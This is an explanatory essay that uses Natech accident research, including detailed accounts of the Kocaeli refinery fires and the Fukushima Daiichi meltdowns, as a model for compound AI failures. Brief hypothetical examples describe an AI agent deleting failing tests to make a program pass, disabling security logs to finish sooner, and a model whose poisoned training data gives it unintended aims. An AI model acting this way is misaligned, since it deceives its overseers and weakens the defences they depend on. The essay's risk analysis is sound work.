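# Natech and Multi-Hazard Analysis as a Model for Compound AI Failures

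## What are a Natech accident and a compound AI failure?

A Natech accident occurs when a natural hazard triggers a technological accident, such as a fire, an explosion or a toxic release. A hazard is a process or event that can cause harm. The 2011 meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan are the best-known case, but much of the research concerns refineries, chemical plants and pipelines. The methods used in this research deal with accidents in which one event triggers another, makes it more likely, or disables the defences against it. Artificial intelligence (AI) might fail in a similar way, for instance if an AI system began to act against its developers' intentions during a cyberattack or a war.

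At 03:02 on 17 August 1999, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck Kocaeli, one of Turkey's industrial heartlands, and killed about 17,500 people. Girgin (2011), in *The natech events during the 17 August 1999 Kocaeli earthquake*, reconstructed events at the TUPRAS oil refinery, largely from the accounts of safety managers who were there. Fires started in three places at once. A 115-metre stack collapsed and broke 63 pipes, and the floating roofs of four naphtha tanks bounced against the tank walls and struck sparks. The earthquake also cut the grid power, wrecked the pumps and pipelines that supplied the refinery's water, and sloshed much of the reserve water out of its uncovered tanks. Crews nearly had the tank fires under control when a flange gave way and burning naphtha poured out. They gave up that evening. The tank farm burned for five days, and it took foreign help to put it out.

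Across the bay, about 6,500 tonnes of acrylonitrile, a toxic and highly flammable liquid, escaped from the AKSA fibre plant. AKSA had an emergency generator, but it stood close to the leaking tanks and was not explosion-proof, so staff had to move it before they could start it. Officials ordered evacuations around both sites while people still lay under collapsed buildings. According to Cruz (2025), in *From Risk Management to Risk Governance*, the search and rescue teams at the refinery withdrew too, leaving trapped victims behind.

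Both companies had emergency plans, and both were known to comply with Turkish safety rules. Their plans assumed an accident during normal operation, with power, water and outside help available. The refinery had been warned in 1967, when a more distant earthquake started a fire in its crude-oil unit, which the staff put out. Girgin thinks it quite likely that people there had forgotten this by 1999.

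### The word and its place in policy

Cruz and Suarez-Paba (2019), in *Advances in Natech research*, date the first studies of Natech accidents to the end of the 1970s. The term "na-tech" is usually credited to Showalter and Myers (1994), in *Natural disasters in the US as release agents of oil, chemicals*, but Showalter (1995), in *Natural Hazards as the Cause of Toxic Spills in the United States*, traced it to a 1992 work by the same pair. For the 1994 paper, Showalter and Myers sent a questionnaire to the emergency agencies of all 50 US states about the years 1980 to 1989. The survey pointed to a rising number of combined accidents and to cursory preparations for them. Showalter attributed the cursory preparations to "agent-specific" planning, in which a state would have one plan for floods and another for chemical spills, but rarely one for a flood that causes a spill.

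Natech policy has mostly followed accidents. In August 2002 the river Elbe flooded a Czech chemical works, lifted its chlorine tanks and tore the safety valves off a full one, releasing over 80 tonnes of chlorine (Krausmann and Necci, 2021, *Thinking the unthinkable*). *Natech Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2017), a guideline from the UN's disaster-reduction office, UNISDR, says awareness of Natech risk in Europe has grown steadily since those floods. The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012 now requires operators of hazardous plants to identify and evaluate dangers such as floods and earthquakes in their safety reports. Japan tightened its law on petroleum sites after an earthquake set a refinery on fire in 2003, and the OECD added a Natech addendum to its chemical-accident principles in 2015. The UN office, now called UNDRR, officially defines Natech as "Natural hazard triggered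 technological accident", a definition that its publication *Natech* credits to Showalter and Myers.

The guideline also warns that operators tend to assume, wrongly, that the safety barriers they built for ordinary accidents will also work in a Natech accident. A safety barrier is equipment or a procedure that prevents an accident or limits its harm. As Kocaeli illustrates, the natural event that breaks the tank may also break the alarm, the containment dike and the water main. Planning still lags behind this advice. Girgin, Necci and Krausmann (2019), in *Dealing with cascading multi-hazard risks in national risk assessment*, found that governments did not yet consider Natech risks systematically when they ranked national risks.

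*A comprehensive analysis of the occurrence of Natech events* (Ricci, Casson Moreno and Cozzani, 2021) identified 9,100 Natech events over about 70 years in six accident databases, about 1% of all the records. Weather triggered 86% of them and earthquakes only about 2%. The 1% figure is uncertain. About 85% of the events come from a single US register, which relies on calls from members of the public, while Asia, which has the most natural disasters of any region, contributes only 67. The study also excluded nuclear plants. Cruz reports that another group, using different sorting rules, retrieved over 32,000 Natech events from the same US register, or about 4% of its reports.

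Even if Natech accidents are a small share of all accidents, they can be a large problem for a single plant. Ricci and colleagues put the frequency of a major hurricane on the US south coast at about 2 in 100 per year. The tolerable frequency for a severe industrial accident is usually below 1 in 100,000 per year. At those rates, a plant in the hurricanes' path would exceed that limit if just one in a thousand major hurricanes caused such an accident there.

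### Misalignment, misuse and their combination

Writers on AI safety often sort dangers by their source. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, for example to write malicious software or to help design a biological weapon. The system may work exactly as designed. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. For example, an AI agent told to make sure a program passes all its tests might delete the tests that fail, which follows the instruction literally but is not what the programmer wanted.

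A compound AI failure is one in which misalignment occurs together with misuse or armed conflict and they affect each other's likelihood or harm. A chatbot giving odd answers during a war is not a compound failure if the war and the answers do not affect each other.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, expect most real AI risks to combine several causes. They argue that misuse can lead to misalignment by corrupting a system's training, and that competitive pressure can worsen misalignment by rushing systems into service. They also cite a review of over 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fitted no single category. The review shows how people describe AI risks, but not how often the combinations occur. The closest AI equivalent to the Natech records is the AI Incident Database, which has over 1,000 cases. The examples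 that Grey and Segerie draw from it (car crashes, biased hiring, leaks of personal data) each involve one kind of failure. The case for compound AI failures therefore rests mostly on argument, whereas Natech research can draw on records of thousands of combined accidents.

### How one event can affect another

Multi-hazard analysis assesses several hazards and how they affect one another. In *Hazard interactions and interaction networks (cascades) within multi-hazard methodologies*, Gill and Malamud (2016) complain that people often apply the label to work that only overlays separate hazard maps. They had earlier compared 21 natural hazards pair by pair, the kind of comparison an interaction matrix records, and identified 90 possible interactions.

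Most of the natural examples below are theirs. The rain-soaked hillsides come from Cruz, and the earthquake in cold weather comes from Alexander and Pescaroli's *What are cascading disasters?* (2019). The AI examples are hypothetical.

| Relation | Meaning | Natural example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering | One event directly causes another. | Heavy rain from a hurricane sets off landslides. | Saboteurs corrupt a model's training data, and the model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. |
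| Increased probability | One event changes conditions so that another becomes likelier, without directly causing it. | A typhoon soaks hillsides, which makes landslides likelier when an earthquake follows. | A war leads a government to shorten its safety tests, which makes it likelier that a misaligned system enters service. |
| Amplification (also catalysis) | One event or condition makes the effect of another stronger. | A storm causes worse floods where a city has covered the ground. | An AI agent switches off a company's security logs to finish a task sooner, and criminals who break in later do more damage. |
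| Impedance | One event or condition makes another less likely or weaker. | A storm dampens a city fire before the buildings collapse. | Shelling cuts the power to a data centre and stops a misaligned system that was running there. |
| Coincidence | Two events overlap in time or place without either causing the other. | An earthquake strikes during a spell of intense cold. | A bank's AI adviser goes wrong in the same week as an unrelated gang uses another AI system for fraud. |
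| Cascade | Each event in a chain sets off the next. | A storm triggers landslides, the landslides dam a river, and the river floods. | Hackers tamper with a military AI system, the system reports an attack that is not happening, and a commander orders a strike. |

Gill and Malamud treat triggering and increased probability as ends of a continuum, and tell them apart by whether a threshold is crossed. Rain triggers a landslide if it saturates a slope until the slope gives way, and makes one more likely if it weakens the slope without bringing it down. A single earthquake can do both, bringing down some slopes within minutes or days and leaving others unstable for months or years. The distinction is useful because a trigger creates an emergency, while a rise in probability leaves time to inspect the slope, or to run the safety tests that the government skipped.

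*Anthropogenic processes, natural hazards, and interactions in a multi-hazard framework (2017)* limits impedance to inadvertent effects. It excludes deliberate measures such as engineered defences, so a sea wall is a safety barrier rather than an example of impedance. The shelled data centre qualifies because the shelling was not aimed at the misaligned system.

### Dependence and superadditive harm

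People who call two risks "compounding" may mean that the events are positively dependent or that their harm is superadditive. Events A and B are positively dependent if P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B), which is the chance of both occurring if they were independent. Their harm is superadditive if A and B together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between the two. Let A be a criminal attack that uses AI and B a misaligned action by the victim's own AI system. Each has a 10% chance of happening in a given year. A alone costs $10 million, and B alone costs $20 million.

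| Case | Chance of both in a year | Loss if both happen | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent events, additive harm | 1% | $30 million | $3.0 million |
| Dependent events, additive harm | 5% | $30 million | $3.0 million |
| Independent events, superadditive harm | 1% | $100 million | $3.7 million |
| Dependent events, superadditive harm | 5% | $100 million | $6.5 million |

Dependence by itself leaves the average untouched. The bad events bunch into the same years, which matters to an insurer that has to survive a $30 million year, but over a long period the bill is the same. Superadditive harm by itself adds $0.7 million. The two together add $3.5 million, five times as much. If L stands for loss, and L(A) and L(B) are the losses when only one event happens, the reason is visible in the formula for the average:

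Average loss = P(A) × L(A) + P(B) × L(B) + P(A and B) × [L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B)]

The last term is the chance of an overlap multiplied by the extra harm it causes. If the extra harm is zero, dependence does not change the average harm. If overlaps are very rare, even a large extra harm adds little to the average, though an overlap may still be catastrophic in the year it happens.

Triggering and increased probability are therefore claims about the first factor, and amplification is usually a claim about the second. Unrelated events that coincide are not dependent, but one can still worsen the harm from the other. Gill and Malamud give the example of a volcanic eruption that overlaps with a tropical storm. Ash blocks the drains, and the flood is worse than the storm alone would have caused. Two events can also be dependent without one causing the other. In Kocaeli, the earthquake both started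 the fires and cut off the water supply. When several components or barriers fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Girgin cites a survey of 19 industrial sites in the region, all of which had lost electricity, lost water or water pressure, and been short of staff.

The harm at Kocaeli was almost certainly superadditive as well. A refinery that loses only its water has to shut down, and one that catches fire with full water pressure has a fair chance of putting the fire out. Girgin judges that the loss of power and water made both accidents worse, though nobody can know how much less damage the fire would have done with working pumps. Nor can anyone know how many of the people trapped under the rubble would have survived if rescuers had not had to leave them.

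An argument about compound AI failures needs separate evidence for each factor. Evidence that wars make misaligned systems more likely to enter service doesn't show that such a system does more damage in wartime. Hazard science is less helpful here than its vocabulary suggests, because Gill and Malamud deliberately excluded malicious acts, including terrorism and aspects of warfare, from their hazard groups. They accept that a bomb beside a dam can start a cascade, but their framework doesn't cover the bomber. It is unclear which of the field's methods still work when the events are AI failures, attacks and wars.

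## How did an earthquake and a tsunami disable the Fukushima Daiichi plant?

Fukushima Daiichi had six reactors on Japan's Pacific coast and belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid, and a tsunami then knocked out almost all of its backup power. The three reactors that were running had shut down automatically, as designed, but all three melted down because a reactor needs cooling long after it stops producing power.

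### Why a stopped reactor still needs cooling

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction, which control rods can stop almost at once. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and release more heat as they decay. Operators cannot switch off this decay heat, which amounts to a few per cent of the reactor's full power in the first minutes after shutdown and less than one per cent after a day. In a large reactor, even one per cent of full power boils away tonnes of water an hour. Without new water, the fuel is eventually uncovered, overheats and melts.

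At Fukushima Daiichi the fuel sat under water in a steel pressure vessel, inside a second, airtight shell called the containment. After a normal shutdown, pumps carried the decay heat to the sea. The large pumps ran on alternating current (AC) from the grid or from diesel generators. The gauges, control-room switches and many of the valves ran on direct current (DC) from batteries, which should have lasted eight hours. Some emergency pumps ran on steam from the reactor, but operators needed battery power to control them.

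### From the earthquake to the blackout

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake began at 14:46, about 150 km from the plant. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running. Unit 4 was down for repairs, with all its fuel in a storage pool, and Units 5 and 6 were down for inspection with fuel still in their cores. The shaking collapsed a transmission tower and wrecked equipment in a substation, which cut off all grid power, according to the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). A backup line from a neighbouring utility failed because the sockets did not match, according to the Japanese parliament's inquiry, as cited in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015).

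The earthquake had so far disabled one safety barrier. The next one, the diesel generators, started within about a minute, and the reactors were cooling normally.

The earthquake had also triggered a tsunami by deforming the sea floor, and it worsened the tsunami's effect by lowering the coast. The coastline sank by an average of 0.8 metres, according to the *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident* (2011), a chronology by the US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Seawalls along the coast sank with it.

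Japan's weather agency forecast a 3-metre tsunami at 14:49 and a 6-metre one at 15:15. The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, learned of both warnings from television. The agency raised its forecast to 10 metres or more at 15:30, three minutes after the first wave reached the plant. That wave was about 4 metres high, and the breakwater stopped it. The second wave, the largest, came about ten minutes later. INPO estimates from water marks on the buildings that it was 14 to 15 metres high. The plant was designed for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level, so the buildings there stood in 4 to 5 metres of water.

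Between 15:37 and 15:41, the tsunami directly triggered a station blackout at Units 1 to 5, meaning that they had no AC power from either the grid or the backup generators. Within minutes, Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost battery power because water had reached the DC panels. Unit 3's battery stayed dry. In the control room shared by Units 1 and 2, the lights faded and the gauges stopped working.

Water got into Unit 1 so quickly partly because a protective door was open. Workers had opened it for a scheduled job and left it open when they evacuated after the earthquake, according to TEPCO's *Additional examination of station black-out due to tsunami*. The wave and its debris broke the remaining shutter, and the main switchgear stood just inside. The earthquake had not damaged the door, but the evacuation it caused left the door useless as a flood barrier.

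### The generators that survived

Only one of the plant's 13 diesel generators kept supplying power. The tsunami could stop a generator without flooding it, because most of them relied on seawater for cooling and the pumps that supplied it stood only 4 metres above sea level. If a cooling pump stops, a protective relay shuts the generator down about a minute later, before the engine overheats. TEPCO thinks that Unit 2's first generator stopped in this way. The two generators at Unit 5 also stopped, and TEPCO's engineers found no flood marks on them.

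TEPCO had added three air-cooled generators, which needed no seawater, one each at Units 2, 4 and 6, and had placed them above ground level. INPO reports that some of them survived the wave. At Units 2 and 4, however, the switchgear (the cabinets, breakers and metal bars that carry a generator's current to the pumps) was below ground. Unit 2's air-cooled generator stood on the ground floor of a separate building, with its switchgear one floor down. Once the basements flooded, the air-cooled generators at these two units could not power the pumps, even if they could still run.

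Unit 6 stood on ground 3 metres higher. Its air-cooled generator and enough of its switchgear stayed dry, so it could still generate power without seawater and distribute it. By 05:00 the next day, workers had run a cable from Unit 6 to Unit 5. Unit 5's reactor had been off since January and produced little decay heat, which gave them time. Neither unit was damaged.

Neighbouring units at Daiichi could share power, and TEPCO's emergency plans relied on this. Sharing protects against a fault in one unit, but it was useless at Units 1 to 4 because the tsunami had cut power to both units in each pair. This was a common-cause failure, like the one at Kocaeli.

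The damage also hindered outside help. TEPCO sent for mobile generators, but broken roads and traffic delayed them, and they were too heavy for helicopters to carry. When they began to arrive late that evening, the plant had hardly any working switchgear to connect them to.

### Three meltdowns

The three reactors lost power within minutes of one another, but their cores melted days apart. The times below come from the National Research Council, and those for core damage are estimates.

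| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC power lost | 15:37, 11 March | 15:41, 11 March | about 15:37, 11 March |
| Battery power lost | 15:46, 11 March | 15:46, 11 March | early 13 March |
| Installed cooling stopped | with the power, 11 March | about 13:30, 14 March | 02:45, 13 March |
| Core damage began | evening of 11 March | between the evening of 14 March and early 15 March | early 13 March |
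| Hydrogen explosion | 15:36, 12 March | none | 11:01, 14 March |

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which pipes steam through a tank of cold water and returns the condensed water to the reactor. It needs no pump, but its valves must be open. A control circuit monitored the system for broken pipes and was wired to treat a loss of its own power as a break. When the DC supply failed, the circuit signalled all four valves to close. Closing them is sensible when a pipe leaks, but on 11 March this safety feature worsened the effects of the blackout by shutting off the only cooling the reactor had. Two of the valves were inside the containment, where nobody could reach them.

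The operators had no working gauges to show that the condenser had failed. For a while they inferred from the sound of steam and a visible plume that it was working, but they gave up on it at about 18:30. TEPCO later estimated that core damage started at 18:50. At 21:19 a revived gauge showed the water 20 centimetres above the fuel, but that reading was almost certainly wrong. The plant's emergency centre did not fully grasp that the condenser had failed until 23:50.

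The same loss of power had the opposite effect at Unit 2. The operators had started a steam-driven pump just before the power failed. Its valve motors seem to have lost power before the control circuit could signal the valves to close, so the valves stayed open and the pump ran for almost three days with nobody controlling it. Valves of this kind take 20 to 30 seconds to close, so the order in which a few circuits got wet probably determined which reactor melted first.

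Unit 3 still had battery power, and its operators could monitor the reactor. Early on 13 March they switched off their last steam-driven pump because they were worried it might break. They planned to use a diesel fire pump instead, but first they had to lower the reactor's pressure, and the relief valves would not open. Colleagues in the emergency centre knew of the plan but had not told Yoshida. When the news got through, someone in the noisy room misheard the Japanese word for "manually" as "automatically", so for a time Yoshida thought the pump had stopped by itself. Workers used batteries from their own cars to power the valves. Fresh water went in at 09:25, after more than six hours without cooling. The National Research Council doubts that the original plan would have worked, because the fire pump was probably too weak.

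Like the emergency planners at Kocaeli, TEPCO assumed in its manuals that the power would be on. The manuals covered accidents that began inside the plant, and their procedures required operators to read gauges and turn switches that no longer worked.

### How the explosions spread the accident

The metal tubes that hold reactor fuel are made largely of zirconium, which reacts with steam when it gets hot enough:

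Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

The reaction gives off heat, which speeds it up further. Computer simulations suggest that Unit 1 produced about 900 kg of hydrogen. Pressure in its containment rose to almost twice the design value while workers tried to open the vents by hand, in the dark and in high radiation. They succeeded at about 14:30 on 12 March, after finding a compressor to drive a valve. By then hydrogen had probably been leaking into the reactor building for hours, perhaps because the pressure had stretched the bolts on the containment's lid, and the hydrogen in the building exploded at 15:36.

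Explosions at one reactor damaged the barriers protecting another. Forty workers had spent the day dragging a 200-metre power cable, which weighed more than a tonne, through the wreckage to Unit 2, and they connected it at 15:30. Six minutes later, debris from an explosion at Unit 1 damaged the cable, the mobile generator and the hoses that crews had laid to pump seawater into both reactors. The explosion at Unit 3 on 14 March destroyed a fire engine and hoses in use there and halted work at Unit 2, whose steam-driven pump failed a few hours later.

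The cascade that began with the earthquake ended with an explosion in Unit 4 at about 06:14 on 15 March, although that unit's reactor contained no fuel. The damage suggests that the hydrogen came from the meltdown in Unit 3. The two units had linked ventilation, so hydrogen leaving Unit 3 could flow backwards through the ducts of Unit 4's gas-treatment system into that unit's building. People had feared that the water in Unit 4's storage pool had boiled away and that the old fuel in it was making hydrogen, but there is no evidence that this happened.

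The explosion at Unit 1 may have prevented one at Unit 2, an example of impedance. The blast knocked a panel out of Unit 2's wall, and hydrogen may have drifted out through the hole before it could build up. The National Research Council calls this plausible but unproven, since much of the top floor lay above the opening.

Officials evacuated everyone within 20 km and told people up to 30 km away to stay indoors. They were supposed to coordinate the response from an emergency centre 5 km from the plant, but the earthquake and tsunami had cut nearly all its communications. The centre also had no filters to keep out radioactive material, and its staff had to leave on 14 March. Grid power returned to Units 1 and 2 on 20 March and to Unit 3 two days later.

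### Fukushima Daini and Onagawa

Several other nuclear plants on the same coast went through the same earthquake and tsunami without melting down. The distances in the table come from the National Research Council. The rest of the table comes from Synolakis and Kânoğlu, who put the wave at Daiichi slightly lower than INPO does.

| Plant | Distance from epicentre | Wave height | Ground level | Grid lines lost | Generators lost |
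|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 80 km | 13 m | 14.8 m | 4 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 150 km | 13 m | 10 to 13 m | 6 of 6 | 12 of 13 |
| Fukushima Daini | 160 km | 9 m | 12 m | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 |
| Tokai Daini | 260 km | 5 m | 8 m | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

A Japan Atomic Industrial Forum paper, reported by NS Energy, compared these four plants and concluded that the key difference was that the other three each kept some source of power.

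Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO plant about 12 km south of Daiichi, came closest to the same fate. All four of its reactors were running, and flooding damaged the cooling pumps and power distribution at three of them. But one grid line and the batteries still worked, so the operators could read gauges and work valves from the control room. They brought the pressure down within eight hours and had switched to low-pressure water by midnight. Crews then laid new power cables and replaced motors, and by the morning of 15 March all four reactors were cold. Operators at the two plants had presumably had the same training. The National Research Council calls Daini a huge success for its emergency procedures, and adds that some power sources had survived. The procedures seem unlikely to have worked without that power.

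Onagawa was the closest plant to the epicentre, and its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on higher ground. In 1968 a committee of the company's engineers asked local people about past tsunamis and concluded that the likely maximum was about 3 metres. It also considered the great tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose heights at the site were unknown, and set the ground level at 14.8 metres. In 2011 the site sank by a metre, which left the ground less than a metre above the 13-metre wave. Seawater still got into a reactor building's basement through a pump conduit and stopped two generators by flooding their cooling pumps.

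At Daiichi, TEPCO had instead cut a bluff about 30 metres high down to 10 metres. The lower ground made it easier to land heavy equipment and pump seawater up to the reactors. It also put the buildings nearer to bedrock, which reduces shaking in an earthquake, but it exposed the plant to tsunamis.

These margins matter because floodwater that stops just below the switchgear does little harm, while slightly higher water can disable every unit on the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency's fact-finding report, *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011), describes this kind of sudden increase in damage as a "cliff edge".

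### Did the shaking damage the reactors first?

The earthquake cut the grid power, but experts disagree about whether it also damaged equipment inside the plant before the tsunami arrived. If it did, a higher seawall would not be enough to protect similar reactors.

The parliamentary commission of inquiry thought TEPCO had been too quick to blame the tsunami. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu's summary of its report, the commission suggested that the shaking itself had damaged equipment and might have started a loss of cooling. There were some grounds for suspicion, since by INPO's figures the shaking exceeded the design values at three of the six units. At Unit 2, the peak acceleration was 550 gal, against a design value of 438. When INPO published its chronology in November 2011, nobody had yet been able to inspect the reactors in detail.

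TEPCO responded by checking when the equipment failed. If the water had knocked out the power, equipment further along the water's path should have failed later. Engineers at TEPCO measured the shortest route from the seaside road to each pump, generator and switchgear cabinet, and plotted these distances against the recorded failure times. The seawater pumps failed first, followed by the equipment inside the buildings, broadly in order of distance. No aftershocks occurred at the times the power failed. Equipment in Unit 1 failed earlier than its distance would predict, which TEPCO attributes to the open door.

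The IAEA agrees. *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* quotes the agency's safety coordinator, Gustavo Caruso, as saying that the reactors were "robust, seismically speaking". The Onagawa plant shook harder than any nuclear plant had before and suffered little damage, which supports his view.

TEPCO is an interested party, and its records have gaps. Unit 4's recorders were out of service, and Unit 1's logged data only once a minute and stopped just before 15:37. Even so, the generators ran for about 50 minutes after the earthquake and then failed within minutes of one another as the water came in, which is very hard to explain by shaking. This timing is not evidence either way about a small leak in a reactor's pipework. Pressure and water levels looked normal after the shutdown, which counts against a large break, but a small one is harder to exclude. Synolakis and Kânoğlu found no confirmation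 of the commission's suspicion in later reports, and they think it would be of secondary importance even if true. That seems right for the meltdowns at Daiichi, because the blackout was enough to cause them, but a leak caused by shaking would matter a good deal for other plants.

### Did risk analysis fail, or did TEPCO ignore it?

The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "profoundly manmade" and wrote that it could have been foreseen and prevented (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2014). The tsunami researchers Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue for this view in detail.

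TEPCO based its original application for the plant on a tsunami height of 3.122 metres, measured in the area after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. The two authors take the millimetre precision as a sign of poor engineering. A study after 2002 raised the figure to 5.7 metres. In 2008 TEPCO calculated heights of 8.4 to 10.2 metres using earthquake models from a government research body, and 8.7 to 9.2 metres using a reconstruction of the tsunami of 869.

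TEPCO acted on neither result. It objected that the government body had not specified a source for the waves, and wanted a survey of old tsunami deposits before accepting the other result. The nuclear regulator received some of this work only on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake.

These were heights at the shore. A long wave that runs into a steep obstacle can climb to more than twice its original height, so an estimate of 10 metres at the shore should have worried the owner of a plant on ground 10 metres high. But in November 2010 TEPCO told a symposium that its plants were safe and that the water at Daiichi would reach at most 5.7 metres. Synolakis and Kânoğlu object that this study assumed a local earthquake of only about magnitude 7.5, used a grid too coarse to represent the breakwater properly, and apparently did not calculate how far the water would run up onto the site.

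The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami had also been a real warning. It flooded the pump house of a nuclear plant at Kalpakkam in India, but the operators shut the reactor down safely.

Acting on the 2008 figures might have saved the plant. Synolakis and Kânoğlu say that generators 6 metres higher would probably have survived, and that this would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The National Research Council was less sure that raising the generators, batteries and switchgear would have been enough. Synolakis and Kânoğlu dismiss this doubt as "politically correct" and compare it to a driver's claim that his brakes might have failed anyway. The doubt seems partly justified, because TEPCO had already put the air-cooled generators for Units 2 and 4 above ground, and they were useless because their switchgear was in the basement. A cheap fix would have had to move all the equipment that carried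 the current, or at least provide a dry place to connect new cables. That still looks feasible between 2008 and 2011, though it would probably have cost more than Synolakis and Kânoğlu estimate.

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, draws a different lesson. Governments have long relied on experts to calculate the chance of a catastrophic nuclear accident. In *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer (2013) argues that the accident supports social scientists who think such calculations cannot work, and asks why people went on trusting them. Part of his answer is that the industry and its supporters explained the accident away. According to Downer (2014), in *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster*, some accounts blamed the circumstances or the way the plant was run, while others blamed its reactor design, General Electric's Mark I, which they called unrepresentative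 or correctable. Both kinds of account implied that the accident had little bearing on other plants. Downer does not think this was all deliberate deception, and in another paper he emphasizes real ambiguities in what experts can know.

TEPCO could follow the published method for estimating tsunami heights and still get a number that was far too low. The method, from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, divided the sea off eastern Japan into segments and gave each one a maximum earthquake based on a past event there. In 2002, Tohoku Electric's calculation for Onagawa used earthquakes of magnitude 8.3 and 8.6 and produced a design tsunami of 13.6 metres. TEPCO applied the same method to Daiichi with a magnitude of about 7.5 and got 5.7 metres. The difference between the two results therefore doesn't show that TEPCO misused the method. Calling the accident preventable can explain it away if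 it means that the method was sound and one company misused it.

The government's hazard maps had a similar flaw. The National Research Council points out that they allowed for earthquakes of up to about magnitude 8 off Fukushima and did not consider a rupture that crossed from one zone into the next. Some seismologists had warned since 2007 that a magnitude 9 earthquake was possible in any region of this type, but the official method had not incorporated this knowledge.

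The Japanese government had put the chance of shaking beyond Daiichi's design values at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per reactor per year. Even at the higher rate, a reactor would have about a 0.4% chance of such shaking in 40 years, roughly the age of the plant. The 2011 earthquake exceeded the design values at three of Daiichi's units, and an earthquake in 2007 had already exceeded those at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant. Two earthquakes are a small sample, and units on one site shake together, but these events are still a reason to doubt the estimates, whether or not TEPCO ignored its tsunami studies.

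## How is the risk of a Natech accident calculated?

In a quantitative risk assessment of a chemical plant, engineers estimate how often each accident they can foresee will happen and how much harm it will do. Nuclear engineers use a similar method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they break an accident into sequences of events and estimate the probability and harm of each sequence. A conventional study of a chemical plant starts from faults inside the plant, such as a corroded pipe or a stuck valve.

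Since 2007, Giacomo Antonioni, Valerio Cozzani and colleagues, many of them at the University of Bologna, have extended the chemical industry's method to natural hazards. They kept most of its steps. *Industrial accidents triggered by natural hazards* (Krausmann, Cozzani and colleagues, 2011) names two additions: models of how natural events damage equipment, and a procedure for several releases at once.

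The calculation is a chain of three probabilities. Necci and Krausmann (2022), in *Natech risk management*, a guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, write it roughly like this:

P(accident) = P(hazard) × P(release | hazard) × P(accident | release)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(release | hazard) is the chance that a tank releases its contents if the flood or earthquake happens. The result cannot exceed P(hazard), because each flood can trigger at most one accident of a given kind.

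### From the flood to the damaged tank

The analyst begins with the frequency and intensity of the hazard at the site. Hydrologists describe floods by their return period, the average time between floods of a given size. The yearly frequency f is one divided by the return period, so a 500-year flood has a frequency of 0.002. The analyst must measure intensity with a quantity that predicts damage. Krausmann and colleagues use water depth and speed for floods, peak ground acceleration for earthquakes, and the number of strikes per square kilometre per year for lightning.

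The analyst then identifies the equipment that could cause a serious accident, based on the quantity and physical state of its contents. A vessel of gas liquefied under pressure ranks above a tank of ordinary liquid because its contents start turning to vapour as soon as they escape. The ranking also depends on what the analyst wants to protect. Necci and Krausmann give the example of a tank of lubricating oil, which poses little danger to people but may be critical if the aim is to protect a nearby river.

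A fragility curve gives the probability of damage to a piece of equipment as a function of the intensity of the hazard that strikes it. Engineers fit these curves to records of past damage or derive them from the mechanics of the equipment. A common form for earthquakes is:

P(damage | x) = Φ( ln(x / m) / β )

Here x is the ground acceleration, m is the acceleration at which half of such tanks would be damaged, and β describes how gradually the probability rises. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If m is 0.5 g (half the acceleration of gravity) and β is 0.5, the chance of damage is about 8% at 0.25 g, 50% at 0.5 g and 92% at 1 g.

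Necci and Krausmann argue that operators need this step even if their tanks meet the building code, because a code only covers events up to a chosen size. If engineers design a tank for the 500-year earthquake, stronger ones still occur about 0.002 times a year. That frequency is 200 times the usual limit for a severe industrial accident, although not every such earthquake would cause one.

For floods, Antonioni, Landucci and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative assessment of risk due to NaTech scenarios caused by floods*, used a mechanical model instead of a fitted curve. Floodwater presses on a tank from outside and tries to lift it, and the weight and pressure of the liquid inside resist. A nearly empty tank may therefore buckle or float away in a flood that a full one would survive. For each flood, the model gives a critical filling level below which the tank fails. If the tank is equally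 likely to be at any level in its operating range, the probability of failure, written Ψ, is:

Ψ = (critical level − lowest level) / (highest level − lowest level)

In a flood 2 metres deep, for example, a chlorine vessel in the case study fails if it is less than 30.4% full. Its level varies between 1% and 90%, so Ψ is (30.4 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 33%. Liquid propane is only a third as dense as liquid chlorine, so the propane vessels at the same site would fail even when full. Fast water can also tear a horizontal vessel from its supports, and above a critical speed the model sets Ψ to 1 however full the vessel is.

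In an earthquake, full tanks are more likely to fail because the liquid sloshes. A tank therefore needs a separate model for each hazard.

### From damage to harm

A damaged tank doesn't always leak. A buckled wall may hold, but a torn pipe connection always lets the contents out. Strictly, the analyst should multiply the chance of damage by the chance of a release given that damage. However, according to Necci and Krausmann, nobody had studied the statistical relationship between damage and release, so they recommend assuming a release whenever there is doubt. Antonioni and colleagues were similarly cautious. They assumed that a pressurised vessel shifted by a flood loses all its contents within ten minutes, and that an ordinary tank that fails loses them immediately.

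The outcome of a gas release depends on later events, such as whether the gas ignites. Analysts lay these events out in an event tree. Each fork in the tree is a question with a probability for each answer. Multiplying the frequency of the release by the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of the outcome at its end.

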